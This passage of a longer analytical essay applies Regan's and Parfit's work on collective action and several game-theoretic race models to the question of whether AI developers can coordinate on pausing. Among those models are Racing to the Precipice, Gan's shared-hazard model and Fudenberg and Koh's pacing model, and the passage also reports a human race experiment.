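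The signatories wrote that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration. This is a claim about incentives, and it is consistent with each company being able to slow down. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, similarly wrote in his comment on the statement that no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally. Axios called the companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma, but pressure against slowing down alone would also exist in a stag hunt, where each company would want to slow down if its rivals did. The signatures are some evidence that many employees would want their own company to slow down in that case, though the company might choose differently. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, hoped that laboratories would start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government became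 involved.

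## Can every developer do what it ought while all together do wrong?

Even if every developer does the best it can given what its rivals are doing, the industry as a whole may fall short of the best it could do. A group can get a bad result that no member could have improved by acting differently on its own, even when all the members want exactly the same thing.

### Two people and two buttons

Regan's *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980) describes two people, Whiff and Poof, who each have a button and cannot influence whether the other pushes. The single number in each cell of the table measures how good the result is overall, not for either of them individually.

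| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 0 |
| **Whiff does not push** | 0 | 6 |

The case tests act utilitarianism, the theory that an act is right if no other act open to the agent would have better consequences. Suppose neither pushes. Since Poof did not push, Whiff would have reduced the result from 6 units of good to 0 by pushing. Whiff therefore acted rightly, and so did Poof for the same reason. Yet together they produced 6 units when they could have produced 10 if both had pushed.

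If both had pushed, both would also have acted rightly, so act utilitarianism allows the best result but doesn't guarantee it. Regan calls the theory "indeterminate" for this reason, and he thinks many cases of voting, paying taxes and saving resources in a shortage have the same structure.

It may seem obvious that two sensible people of goodwill would both push. J. L. Mackie, a philosopher who defended act utilitarianism, made essentially this argument about a similar example. Regan agrees that Whiff and Poof should push, but denies that act utilitarianism requires it. The theory requires Whiff to push if Poof pushes and not to push if Poof doesn't, even if Poof fails to push because he missed the obvious.

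Requiring the same of both because they are in identical positions doesn't help either, since the best result may require them to act differently. Regan changes the numbers so that the result is worth 3 if both push, 4 if exactly one pushes and 0 if neither does. Their positions are still identical, but they can get at most 3 by acting alike, so they must act differently to get 4.

Another proposal is to judge people by their share of what the group achieves. Regan imagines 100 people who can produce a benefit of 50 units if at least 60 of them take part, while anyone who stays out can do 1 unit of good elsewhere. Fifty-nine are already taking part, and Jones, who is deciding whether to join, cannot change anyone else's mind. If he joins, his share is 50/60, or about 0.83 units. That is less than 1, so under this proposal he should stay out, and the group loses 50 units so that he can produce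 1 elsewhere. The proposal does not solve the two-button case either. If neither Whiff nor Poof pushes, each gets credit for 3 units, and either of them would still reduce the result to nothing by pushing alone.

### What a rule about acts cannot guarantee

Regan wants two guarantees from a moral theory. The individual guarantee is that anyone who satisfies the theory produces the best result open to them, given what others do. The group guarantee is that if everyone satisfies the theory, they produce the best result open to them together. Act utilitarianism offers only the individual guarantee. In the two-button case, the rule "always push" offers only the group guarantee. If both obey, the result is 10, but if Poof disobeys, Whiff must still push, which produces 0 when not pushing would have produced 6.

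No theory can offer both guarantees if it judges only acts, that is, if satisfying it depends on what people do and not on how they decide or what they believe. To prove this, Regan supposes that there is such a theory and derives a contradiction:

1. Suppose Poof does not push. The theory must leave Whiff some way to satisfy it, or it would demand the impossible.
2. By the individual guarantee, Whiff can satisfy it only by not pushing, which produces 6 instead of 0. Since the theory judges only acts, it cannot ask anything more of him.
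3. The same reasoning applies to Poof when Whiff does not push. So if neither pushes, both satisfy the theory.
4. The result is then 6, but the group guarantee requires 10.

The second step depends on the restriction to acts like pushing and not pushing. Regan mentions a theory that escapes the proof by adding a silly requirement. If the other person does not push, you must not push either, and you must also hold your finger farther from your button than he holds his. Whiff and Poof can't both do that, so they can both satisfy the theory only if both push. Nobody would adopt this theory, but it offers both guarantees in this case by requiring something besides the right choice about the button.

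Rules for AI developers face the same difficulty. Suppose a universal pause would be the safest result and a lone pause would be more dangerous than no pause. The rule "pause" produces the safest result if everyone obeys, but it requires a developer to make things worse when its rivals continue. The rule "do whatever is safest given what your rivals are doing" avoids that, but every developer can obey it while all of them continue. No rule that concerns only who pauses and who continues can avoid both problems.

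### Co-operating with whoever else is willing

Regan's own theory, co-operative utilitarianism, judges more than acts. It requires each person to co-operate with whoever else is co-operating to produce the best result possible, given what everyone else does. He sketches it in five steps:

1. Be ready to do your part in a joint effort.
2. Work out who else is willing and understands the situation.
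3. Find out how the rest are behaving or would behave.
4. Identify the best plan for the co-operators, given the behaviour of the rest.
5. Do your part in that plan.

If Poof is selfish and refuses to push, Whiff has nobody to co-operate with. The best plan for a group of one is not to push, so Whiff satisfies the theory by following it. If both satisfy the theory, however, each has correctly recognised the other as willing, and the best plan for the two of them is to push. If neither pushes, at least one of them was unwilling or mistaken. The theory therefore offers both guarantees, and each person can satisfy it whatever the others do.

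Co-operation in this sense requires more than the right acts. Suppose Poof is selfish but wrongly believes that pushing will benefit him, and Whiff predicts this and pushes too. They produce 10 units of good, but Regan denies that they have co-operated, because Poof was not trying to achieve anything with Whiff. Two well-meaning people can also fail to co-operate because each thinks the other is selfish. Co-operators need a common goal, an understanding of what their acts would do together, and some knowledge that the others have these too. In principle these beliefs can be nested without end, since Whiff can have beliefs about what Poof believes about Whiff's beliefs. Regan thinks the first few levels are enough, provided that nobody holds a false belief at a higher level.

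An agreement does not replace co-operation in Regan's sense. If Whiff and Poof agree to push and both break the agreement, each has still done the best he could, given that the other broke it. People often keep such an agreement only because they expect the others to keep it, and that expectation is already part of co-operation. They can also co-operate without an agreement if they are confident enough in each other.

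The second step looks circular, because whether Whiff should count Poof as a co-operator seems to depend on whether Poof counts Whiff. Regan answers with a procedure that starts by treating everyone as a possible co-operator. Each person removes anyone who is unwilling or has made a mistake, works out the best plan for those who remain, and checks again until there are no more mistakes to find. Regan concedes that people cannot do all this in practice, and says they should instead estimate as best they can who is willing and act on the best plan for that group.

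This shortcut can fail. A developer that overestimated its rivals' willingness to pause could end up pausing alone, and one that underestimated it could continue when all of them would have paused. The theory identifies what developers have to learn about each other, but not how they could learn it.

### When each has a different aim

Whiff and Poof fail even though act utilitarianism gives them the same aim. Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a theory that gives people different aims can fail more badly. He calls a theory "directly collectively self-defeating" when it is certain that, if everyone successfully follows it, each person will achieve the aims it gives them less well than if nobody had followed it. The theory that each person should do what is best for himself is self-defeating in this way when people face a prisoner's dilemma.

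Ordinary morality has the same problem, because it tells parents to put their own children first, lawyers their own clients, and governments their own citizens. In one of Parfit's examples, two parents who cannot communicate can each save either their own child from some harm or the other's child from a somewhat greater harm. Suppose the lesser harm means two weeks in hospital and the greater means three. Each cell shows the weeks in hospital for the first parent's child and then for the second's.

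| | Second parent saves own child | Second parent saves the other's child |
|---|---|---|
| **First parent saves own child** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First parent saves the other's child** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each parent spares their own child two weeks in hospital by choosing to save that child, whatever the other parent does. But if both do this, both children spend three weeks there instead of two. Each parent has done everything their duty to their own child required, yet both children are worse off.

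A theory that gives everyone the same aim can't create the parents' problem. If people have together produced the best possible result, none of them could have improved it by acting differently, so all of them have followed the theory. The parents, by contrast, have to disobey their theory to get the best result. Parfit regards the flaw in Regan-type cases as less serious because the theory may fail to direct people towards the best outcome but doesn't direct them away from it.

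The remedies differ too. Whiff will push once he is sure that Poof will, so reliable information is enough. The parents would need more than information, because a parent who was sure of the other's help would still do best for his own child by saving her himself.

Parfit concludes that ordinary morality needs revising. Where it is self-defeating, everyone should ideally do what would better achieve each person's aims, which here means saving the other's child. Because some people may not comply, he says that each person should give up the priority they give their own children, clients or citizens if they believe that enough others will do the same. "Enough" means k, the smallest number of participants at which even their own children, clients or citizens do better than if nobody had taken part.

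Suppose the fishermen in his example, who feed their children from a shrinking stock, number ten. Holding back takes 4 units of food from a fisherman's own family but adds 1 unit to what every family gets, including his. If m of them hold back, each of their families gets m − 4 units more than if nobody did. This gain becomes positive when m reaches 5, so k = 5. Even then, concern for his own children would lead each of the five to fish more, because holding back takes 4 units from his family and returns only 1. They therefore still need a duty to hold back.

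Whether a race between AI developers is more like the parents' problem or the two-button case depends on what the developers want. If each mainly wants to be first, or to serve its own shareholders or country, their aims differ, and like the parents, they can each pursue their own aim and all achieve it less well. If they all want the lowest overall risk, whoever builds the systems, the race is closer to the two-button case, at least if one developer pausing alone would be worse than none pausing. Anthropic feared this when it dropped its unconditional promise to pause. Two developers that both want safe AI but trust only themselves to lead have different aims. Even where aims differ, the race may not be a true prisoner's dilemma. Parfit doubted that the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union was one, because each side could see much of what the other deployed and respond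 later. AI developers can also respond to each other's releases, though secret research is harder to respond to.

### Group and individual obligations in logic

Logics of agency make it possible to state exactly when a group's obligation implies obligations for its members. The philosopher John Horty developed an approach, also used by Tamminga and Hindriks, in which an agent or group ought to bring about any result that all of its best actions ensure. Its best actions are those that no other available action dominates.

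In the two-button case, the pair's only best action is for both to push, so that is what the pair ought to do. Whiff's better action is to push if Poof pushes and not to push if Poof doesn't. Neither action is better in both cases, so both are among his best actions and he has no obligation to push. The same is true of Poof, so neither member has an obligation to do his part in what the pair ought to do.

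If the result when neither person pushes were 0 instead of 6, pushing would do better than not pushing if the other person pushed and no worse if he did not, so each person, and not just the pair, would have an obligation to push. The universal pause in the earlier example worked the same way because every combination except a pause by all three developers counted as equally bad. If a lone pause is worse than no pause, the developers as a group can have an obligation to pause without any one of them having one.

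A group also isn't always obligated to do everything its members individually ought to do. Suppose two developers discover a flaw that threatens the public, and the result is worth 1 if at least one of them publishes a warning and 0 if neither does. Each developer ought to publish, because publishing leads to a better result if the other stays silent and the same result if the other publishes. But one warning is enough, so the pair ought only to ensure that at least one of them publishes.

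The two developers still can't do wrong together if each does what it ought. This holds whenever the members of a group rank outcomes in the same way and each has an action that does at least as well as any alternative, whatever the others do. If the members switch to these actions one at a time, from any starting combination, no switch makes the result worse. The final combination is therefore at least as good as any other. The argument fails for the two parents, because a switch that is better for one parent's child is worse for the other's.

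A shared plan closes the gap in the two-button case by reducing the possibilities each person has to consider. Suppose Whiff and Poof publicly adopt a plan to push, and each can rely on the other to follow it. Whiff can then ignore the possibility that Poof will not push. He compares 10 for pushing with 0 for not pushing, so he ought to push. The same goes for Poof. If they cannot rely on each other, each must still consider both possibilities, and the plan changes nothing.

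The plan must also be specific enough that every combination of actions it permits is among the best available to the group. Angela and Bob can save a drowning person only if both swim or both take the boat. A plan that let each of them do either would not help, because one might swim while the other took the boat. A plan for both to swim would be specific enough.

### Can a group act wrongly when no member does?

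The philosopher Frank Jackson holds that a group's act can be wrong even though each member's act is right. On this view, when neither Whiff nor Poof pushes, each acts rightly but the pair acts wrongly. The two judgements are consistent because the pair and its members had different alternatives. The pair could have produced 10 units of good, but Whiff could not have done so alone.

Fullhart (2023), in *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory*, defends the more general claim that self-defeat alone is never a reason to reject a theory. He imagines someone proposing a plan, P, for a utopian community, and another member pointing out that life there would go much better if everyone followed a different plan, P*. The proposer replies that he never denied this and claimed only that each person ought to follow P. The other members are unimpressed, but Fullhart argues that a self-defeating theory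 can still be consistent, guide action and provide a standard for criticism. Parfit would accept the proposer's reply from a theory of individual self-interest but not from a moral theory, because on most views morality has to answer the question of how we should all act, and P answers it badly.

A case that Fullhart takes from the philosopher David Estlund poses a further problem for Jackson's view. Two doctors, Slice and Patch, can save a dying patient only by operating together. If just one comes to the hospital, the patient's hopes will rise and her death will be agonising instead of painless. Each doctor has a child at home with a bad but not dangerous case of flu, and each knows that the other will stay home regardless of what he himself does. On Jackson's view, each doctor is right to stay home, but together they are wrong to let the patient die. This seems too lenient on the doctors,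 since neither would have come even if the other had been willing.

Parfit replies to views of this kind that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone. If X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him, neither shot makes a difference to whether he dies. It would be absurd to conclude that neither acted wrongly. They acted wrongly because together they killed him.

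The reply works well for the shooting, because X could have held his fire without making anything worse. It works less well for the doctors. If Slice was wrong to stay home, then presumably he should have gone to the hospital, but going alone would have made the patient's death more painful. Parfit also suggests that someone who has done the best he could alone should also have asked whether he belonged to a group that could have done better, and should have persuaded the group to do so if he could. By that standard, Slice would have acted wrongly if a phone call could have changed Patch's mind, but he knows that it could not.

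Regan's first step, being ready to do one's part, more convincingly explains what Slice did wrong. Staying home was the best he could do once Patch had refused to come, but he was also unwilling to come if Patch did. He could have corrected that unwillingness without Patch's help. A developer that continues while its rivals continue may be making the best choice open to it, and still be at fault if it would have continued even if they had stopped. Outsiders will find it hard to tell such a developer from one that would gladly have stopped if its rivals had, because both continue while their rivals do.

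## Does one developer's restraint reduce the risk if rivals continue?

Unilateral restraint means slowing, pausing or limiting one's own development whatever rivals do. As in the earlier illustration, it may reduce risk, leave it unchanged or increase it. In that illustration, a pause by all three developers reduces risk by 90 units. The table below, whose numbers are also invented, shows how risk might change if only one or two paused.

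| How the benefit depends on participation | One pauses | Two pause | All three pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to participation | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| Only above a threshold | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Only if everyone joins | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Negative for a lone participant | −20 | 10 | 90 |

### Where the danger comes from

If each developer's models are a separate source of danger, one developer's restraint reduces the risk, and each additional developer's restraint reduces it by more. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three developers whose race carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, a figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Each contributes a third of the hazard, so each has about a 37 percent chance of causing a catastrophe (the chance that none of them does is 0.63 × 0.63 × 0.63, or 25 percent). If one stopped completely and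 the others carried on as before, the risk would fall to 60 percent. A second pause would reduce it to 37 percent and a third to zero. The first pause reduces the risk the least because the other two developers could still cause the same catastrophe.

In Gan's model the rivals also adjust their speed. If one developer cuts the share of its computing power that goes to capability research from 50 percent to 0.06 percent, the level that would be best for the three together, the other two cut theirs to 35 percent. The risk falls to 57 percent, compared with 6 percent if all three cut to 0.06 percent. Restraint by one developer achieves 27 percent of the risk reduction that restraint by all three would. The rivals' response depends on the size of the commercial prize relative to what a developer keeps if it loses. With a smaller prize, they may respond to modest restraint by speeding up.

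The risk has a threshold if the world can cope with some dangerous development but not too much. Suppose governments and companies could contain one uncontrolled AI system but not two. If three developers were each on course to produce one, a single pause would achieve nothing because two systems would remain. A second pause would then prevent almost all of the harm. A developer that misjudged the threshold could give up a great deal by holding back without reducing the risk.

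If the danger comes only from the most capable system, every developer may have to take part in a pause for it to reduce the risk. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh define the frontier as the higher of two firms' capabilities and compare it with a safety threshold that rises at a constant rate. When the firms are equally capable, a pause by one does not slow the frontier. When one firm is ahead and pauses, the frontier stops advancing until the other catches up.

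A follower can take longer to catch up than the size of the lead suggests. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan models a follower that is six months behind and initially gets 81 percent of its progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less left to learn from it as the gap closes, so catching up takes 12 months.

Restraint can backfire if it lets a less careful rival take the lead. Gan assumes that the follower learns about safety at half the leader's rate. In this calibration, a monthly ceiling on risk and a delay before using new models for research both reduce the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe but increase the global risk. They slow the leader late in the race, when the follower can catch up at a dangerously high level of capability. Axios reports that American laboratories and policymakers similarly fear that a unilateral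 slowdown would give up the frontier to Chinese developers, whose freely downloadable models are closing the gap.

A pause can raise risk even when there are no rivals. In the model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), computing power keeps growing while a developer waits, so the developer later passes through each capability level faster and spends less time exposed to the dangers there. But it also keeps its current AI system in use for longer. A 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 units of exposure during the wait and avoids 0.201 units later. The added and avoided exposure are equal for a pause that starts in month 12.8, and a later pause raises risk because the developer's current system is already dangerous. This result assumes that the danger of advancing is proportional to speed. If the danger rises faster than that, catching up quickly after an early pause could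 add risk too.

### Caution and the lead

In an early model, the same act of caution can lower or raise the risk of disaster, depending on the size of a developer's lead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety. The team with the highest c − s wins. The probability that its AI causes a disaster is 1 − s, which depends only on the winner's safety level.

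Suppose team A has a capability of 1 and team B has 0.8. B chooses a safety level of 0.6, which gives it a score of 0.2. If A chooses 0.7, it wins with a score of 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 30 percent. If A raises its safety level to 0.75, it still wins and the risk falls to 25 percent. But if A raises it to 0.9, its score drops to 0.1, so B wins and the risk is 40 percent. While A is winning, extra caution by B doesn't change the risk.

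Armstrong and colleagues work out how careful the teams will be by giving each a payoff of 1 for building a successful AI, 0 for a disaster and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and a larger μ makes capability matter more relative to risk-taking.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a small cut in safety, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. The cut also costs it ε in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway, where n is the number of teams. The gain and the cost balance when

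se/μ = 1/n, or s = μ/(en).

"Racing to the Precipice" models a race in which teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. Each team chooses a safety level of μ/(ne), where n is the number of teams, μ is the importance of capability relative to safety in winning, and e is the enmity between teams. If the formula gives 1 or more, the teams choose total safety. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams and the same μ and e, it is 80 percent. Halving the enmity in the two-team case eliminates the risk.

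Knowing more about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. If two teams with full enmity know both their own and each other's capability, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds. The leader then chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the level of enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so it is very cautious when its lead is large and takes little care when a rival is close. More teams usually mean more danger, although the effect can reverse if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal.

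Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, identify five factors that make developers more likely to cooperate: high trust, shared upside, low exposure, low advantage and shared downside. All five fit into one calculation. Let p be the probability that a rival pauses. A developer gets a if both pause, b if it pauses alone, c if it continues alone and d if both continue. Pausing is better for it if

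pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

High trust means a high p, the developer's estimate of the chance that its rival will pause. Shared upside raises a, the payoff when both pause, and low exposure raises b, the payoff from pausing alone. Low advantage reduces c, the payoff from continuing while the rival pauses, and shared downside reduces d, the payoff when both continue. In the earlier stag hunt, a, b, c and d were 4, 0, 3 and 2, so a developer had to be more than two-thirds sure that its rival would pause before pausing was the better choice. If d were 1 instead of 2, it would only need to be more than half sure. In a prisoner's dilemma, trust alone would not help, because continuing gives the developer a higher payoff whatever its rival does.

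Some of these payoffs depend on what developers believe about each other. Askell and colleagues therefore recommend correcting false beliefs, such as the idea that developers' interests conflict more than they do.

### When a moratorium serves a state's own interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that two rival states could each have a selfish reason to stop developing superintelligence. In their model each state either races or pauses. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance that it loses control of its system, a figure they base on expert surveys. A pausing state takes no such risk. Four variables determine what each state should do:

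- The capability gap, Δ, is the leading state's advantage.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. Winning safely is worth 1, and a safe victory by the rival is worth 1 − W.
- C is the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence to each state. It can be greater than 1, so a catastrophe can cost more than winning is worth.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how much luck can outweigh a capability advantage.

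If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where e is now the base of natural logarithms. Racing against a pausing rival multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ). If the two states have equal capabilities and σ = 0.1, the racing state has an 82 percent chance of winning.

Suppose also that W = 1, so losing safely is worth nothing. If the rival pauses, a state that also pauses has an even chance of winning, worth 0.5. A state that races instead wins with probability 0.82 but avoids catastrophe in only 85 percent of its wins, so racing is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). Pausing is better if C is above about 1.6.

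If the rival races, a pausing state wins only 18 percent of the time and remains exposed to the rival's mistakes, so pausing is better only if C is above about 8.9. When C is below that but still high enough that pausing is better if the rival also pauses, the states are in a stag hunt. Roussel and colleagues call this range "Trust", the range below it "Preemption", and the range above it "Safe Harmony".

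Both thresholds fall if winning matters less or the result is less certain. If W is 0.7, a state whose rival pauses prefers to pause once C exceeds 0.8, and a state whose rival races prefers to pause once C exceeds 5.9. If W stays at 1 but σ doubles to 0.2, the thresholds are 0.8 and 2.2.

A state that is ahead may pause alone. In an example with W = 1, σ = 0.1 and C = 2, the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both states made the same choice. The leader prefers to pause even if its rival races, because it would rather accept a somewhat smaller chance of winning safely than the risk of a rushed victory. The state behind prefers to race even if the leader pauses, because racing is its best chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion". By their formulas, the leader's pause reduces the chance of catastrophe from 15 percent to about 6 percent. When the states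 are equal, a lone pause reduces it only to about 12 percent.

The model may overstate the benefit of a lone pause. In the model, the rival is no more reckless than the state that paused, so pausing alone can never increase the risk. A pausing state can also still win, and if both pause, one of them eventually builds superintelligence safely. A pause in this sense is closer to very careful development than to a complete stop. If a state that stopped completely had no chance of winning, its racing rival would always win, and the risk would remain 15 percent. Pausing would then reduce the risk only if every state did it.

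Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly see uncontrolled AI as harmful. They cite public warnings by researchers, opinion polls and the creation of national AI safety institutes. These are evidence of concern, but they do not show how any government weighs a catastrophe against losing to a rival. Whether pausing serves a government's interest depends on that comparison.

### A race between two companies

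In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) study a simple race between two companies. In each round, each company chooses either safe development, which moves it forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moves it forward 1.5 steps. Each earns 1 unit if both choose safe and 2 if both choose unsafe. If their choices differ, the unsafe company earns 2.4 and the safe one 0.6.

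After the fifth round and each later one, the race has a 20 percent chance of ending, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The company that has gone furthest wins 100 units, and companies that tie for the lead split the prize. But a company that wins or ties may suffer a setback that wipes out all its earnings. The probability of a setback is a maximum, p, multiplied by the share of rounds in which that company chose unsafe development.

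Suppose each company must choose once whether to be always safe or always unsafe. Two safe companies each expect 50 + 9 × 1 = 59 units. Two unsafe companies each expect 50 + 9 × 2 = 68 before allowing for a setback and 68(1 − p) after. If only one is unsafe, it wins the whole prize and expects (100 + 9 × 2.4)(1 − p), or 121.6(1 − p), while its safe rival gets 9 × 0.6 = 5.4.

Mutual safety is an equilibrium if a company facing a safe rival cannot gain by switching to unsafe development. This holds when 59 ≥ 121.6(1 − p), or when p is at least about 0.515. Mutual unsafe development is an equilibrium when 68(1 − p) ≥ 5.4, or when p is at most about 0.921. Mutual unsafe development is therefore the only equilibrium when p is below 0.515, both outcomes are equilibria between the two values, and mutual safety is the only equilibrium above 0.921.

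The race therefore changes from one familiar game into another as the danger increases. Below about 0.132, both companies actually do better when both are unsafe. Between 0.132 and 0.515 they face a prisoner's dilemma, and from 0.515 to 0.921 they are in a stag hunt. At p = 0.6 the payoffs are:

| | Always safe | Always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Always safe** | 59, 59 | 5.4, 48.6 |
| **Always unsafe** | 48.6, 5.4 | 27.2, 27.2 |

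A company's restraint doesn't make its rival safer. A company that is safe while its rival is unsafe faces no risk of a setback itself, but it gets only 5.4 units.

The results change if companies can respond to each other. Fernández Domingos and Han add two strategies that copy the rival's previous choice, one starting safe and the other unsafe. Always choosing safe is then not an equilibrium at any of the three values of p they examine (0.1, 0.6 and 0.9), because a rival can choose unsafe once, copy safe choices from then on and win by half a step at little risk. When p is 0.9, the only equilibrium strategy is to start safe and then copy. Against an unsafe rival, a company that does this stays half a step behind, so it never wins but never risks a setback. It expects about 16.6 units, compared with 6.8 if it had been unsafe throughout.

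### What people did in the race

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and 340 completed the experiment. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. Their average age was 28.5, and 44 percent were from South Africa. Each participant played a company and could see both players' previous choices, earnings, risks and progress. They received £2 plus a bonus that depended on the results.

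The maximum setback risk was 10 percent for 97 of these participants, 60 percent for 105 and 90 percent for 136. The race was otherwise the same for all three groups. Before the race, participants chose between gambles so the researchers could measure their willingness to take risks.

Both of the researchers' main preregistered predictions failed. Participants who faced a maximum risk of 90 percent were no safer than those who faced 60 percent. After the first round, both groups chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time. Participants' choices between gambles also did not predict how often they chose unsafe development.

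Participants in the 10 percent group chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time, significantly more than in the other groups. But the researchers added this group after seeing that behaviour did not match their original model. About 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group, so the groups differed in more than maximum risk. When an analysis of later rounds controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the difference was not statistically significant.

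The effect of falling behind comes from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 choices from the second round onwards. When both players had just chosen safe, each extra step a player was ahead was associated with about 25 percent lower odds of choosing unsafe. This was barely statistically significant (p-value 0.048), and not significant when the analysis left out participants' first-round choices (p-value 0.113). The estimate reversed after a player's own unsafe choice, when players who were further ahead were more likely to choose unsafe again. The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe development is therefore weaker than the paper's title suggests.

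Participants' responses to their opponents were clearer. In an analysis that treated each influence separately, their odds of choosing unsafe development were more than twice as high if the opponent had just done so. A safe choice by one developer might therefore encourage a safe choice by its rival. However, the experiment did not assign opponents' choices at random, so the pattern may partly reflect the earlier history of each race. AI companies also face much larger stakes than a bonus of a few pounds, and they can't always see whether a rival is being careful.

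### Harm to others and disagreement about risk

The setback in this experiment harms only the company that suffers it. Suppose that at p = 0.6 each setback also made bystanders lose 10,000 units. The bystanders would have a strong interest in safe development, but the companies' payoffs would not change, so mutual unsafe development would still be an equilibrium. A company that developed safely would also protect bystanders from any setback of its own, but its payoff would not include that benefit.

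The other models include more of the harm, but not all of it. In Gan's model of three developers, a catastrophe destroys what every developer stands to gain, but the model leaves out everyone else's losses. In Roussel and colleagues' model, uncontrolled superintelligence harms both states, but each state considers only the harm to itself. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing would be easier to support if firms took any of society's losses into account.

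These models also generally assume that everyone agrees how dangerous the race is, but real estimates vary widely. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 percent, far below the 75 percent in the AI Futures Project's example, although the estimates do not all concern the same scenario. Roussel and colleagues note that their model leaves out differing beliefs about how harmful a catastrophe would be.

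Disagreement about p can change the result. Suppose one company in the two-strategy race believes that p is 0.4 and the other believes it is 0.95. The first thinks unsafe development is better whatever its rival does, and the second thinks safe development is. The second, more worried company therefore holds back, and the first wins. If the danger affects everyone and the winner also takes fewer precautions, the more worried company's restraint has put the more reckless developer in the lead.

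## When can rivals keep to joint restraint without an enforcer?

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote the exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and ask what coordination would require. Rivals who can observe and respond to each other over a long period can sometimes keep to an agreement without an enforcer, such as a court or a government, because each can punish the other for breaking it by giving up its own restraint.

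### Repeated choices and late news

In single-shot race models, each developer chooses once and nobody can respond. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a developer gets 3 if both pause, 4 if it continues alone, 0 if it pauses alone and 1 if both continue. Suppose the two developers face this choice every quarter and each sees what the other did. Suppose also that both follow a strategy called a grim trigger, in which each pauses until the other continues, then continues forever.

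A developer that breaks the pause gains 1 unit in that quarter, because it gets 4 instead of 3. It then loses 2 units in every later quarter, because it gets 1 instead of 3. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of one unit next quarter. The later losses are worth 2δ/(1 − δ) today, so keeping to the pause is at least as good if

2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1/3.

Two developers that care this much about the future can sustain a pause that neither would choose in a single round.

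Late news weakens the threat. If the rival needs an extra quarter to find out, the cheater gains for two quarters before its losses begin, and the condition becomes δ² ≥ 1/3, or δ ≥ 0.58. With five extra quarters, it is δ⁶ ≥ 1/3, or δ ≥ 0.83. Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2011) prove in *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* that, as long as the delay has an upper limit, sufficiently patient players can sustain the same outcomes as they could with immediate news. For example, if news can arrive up to two rounds late, the players can treat rounds 1, 4, 7 and so on as one game, rounds 2, 5, 8 as another, and rounds 3, 6, 9 as a third, because everyone knows by round 4 what happened in round 1.

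The discount factor, δ, also depends on how likely another round is. If a developer thinks the rivalry has only a 30 percent chance of outlasting its next model, its δ is at most 0.3, however patient it is, so in this example it would break the pause.

### Racing and pacing

An AI race differs from a repeated prisoner's dilemma because capabilities and danger accumulate from one round to the next. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that each choose a development speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research and the preparedness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. A disaster can strike only while the more capable firm is above this threshold, and it would permanently end both firms' profits.

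Before a disaster, a firm with capability Aᵢ and a rival with capability Aⱼ earns profits at the rate

exp(αAᵢ − βAⱼ).

Each firm's progress raises its own profits at rate α and lowers its rival's at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing profile, both firms always develop at full speed. In the pacing profile, what each firm does depends on where the two stand:

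- A firm that is behind races until it catches up.
- A firm that is ahead chooses when to hold back and let its rival draw level, given that the rival is racing.
- Two tied firms race if they are below the safety threshold and advance at speed g if they are on it. If they are above it they pause until safety catches up, unless they are so far above that racing on is better for both.

As an invented example, suppose the firms discount future profits at r = 0.2 a year, α − β is 0.1 and g is 0.5. Suppose also that the hazard, the yearly rate at which disasters strike, is λ at any distance above the threshold. An income that starts at 1 a year and grows at rate x is then worth 1/(r + λ − x). If both firms pace along the threshold, they face no hazard and their profits grow at 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 a year, so pacing is worth 1/0.15 = 6.67 to each. If both race, their profits grow at 0.1 a year and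 racing is worth 1/(0.1 + λ) to each. Racing and pacing are worth the same when λ is 0.05, but racing is worth only 5 when λ is 0.10.

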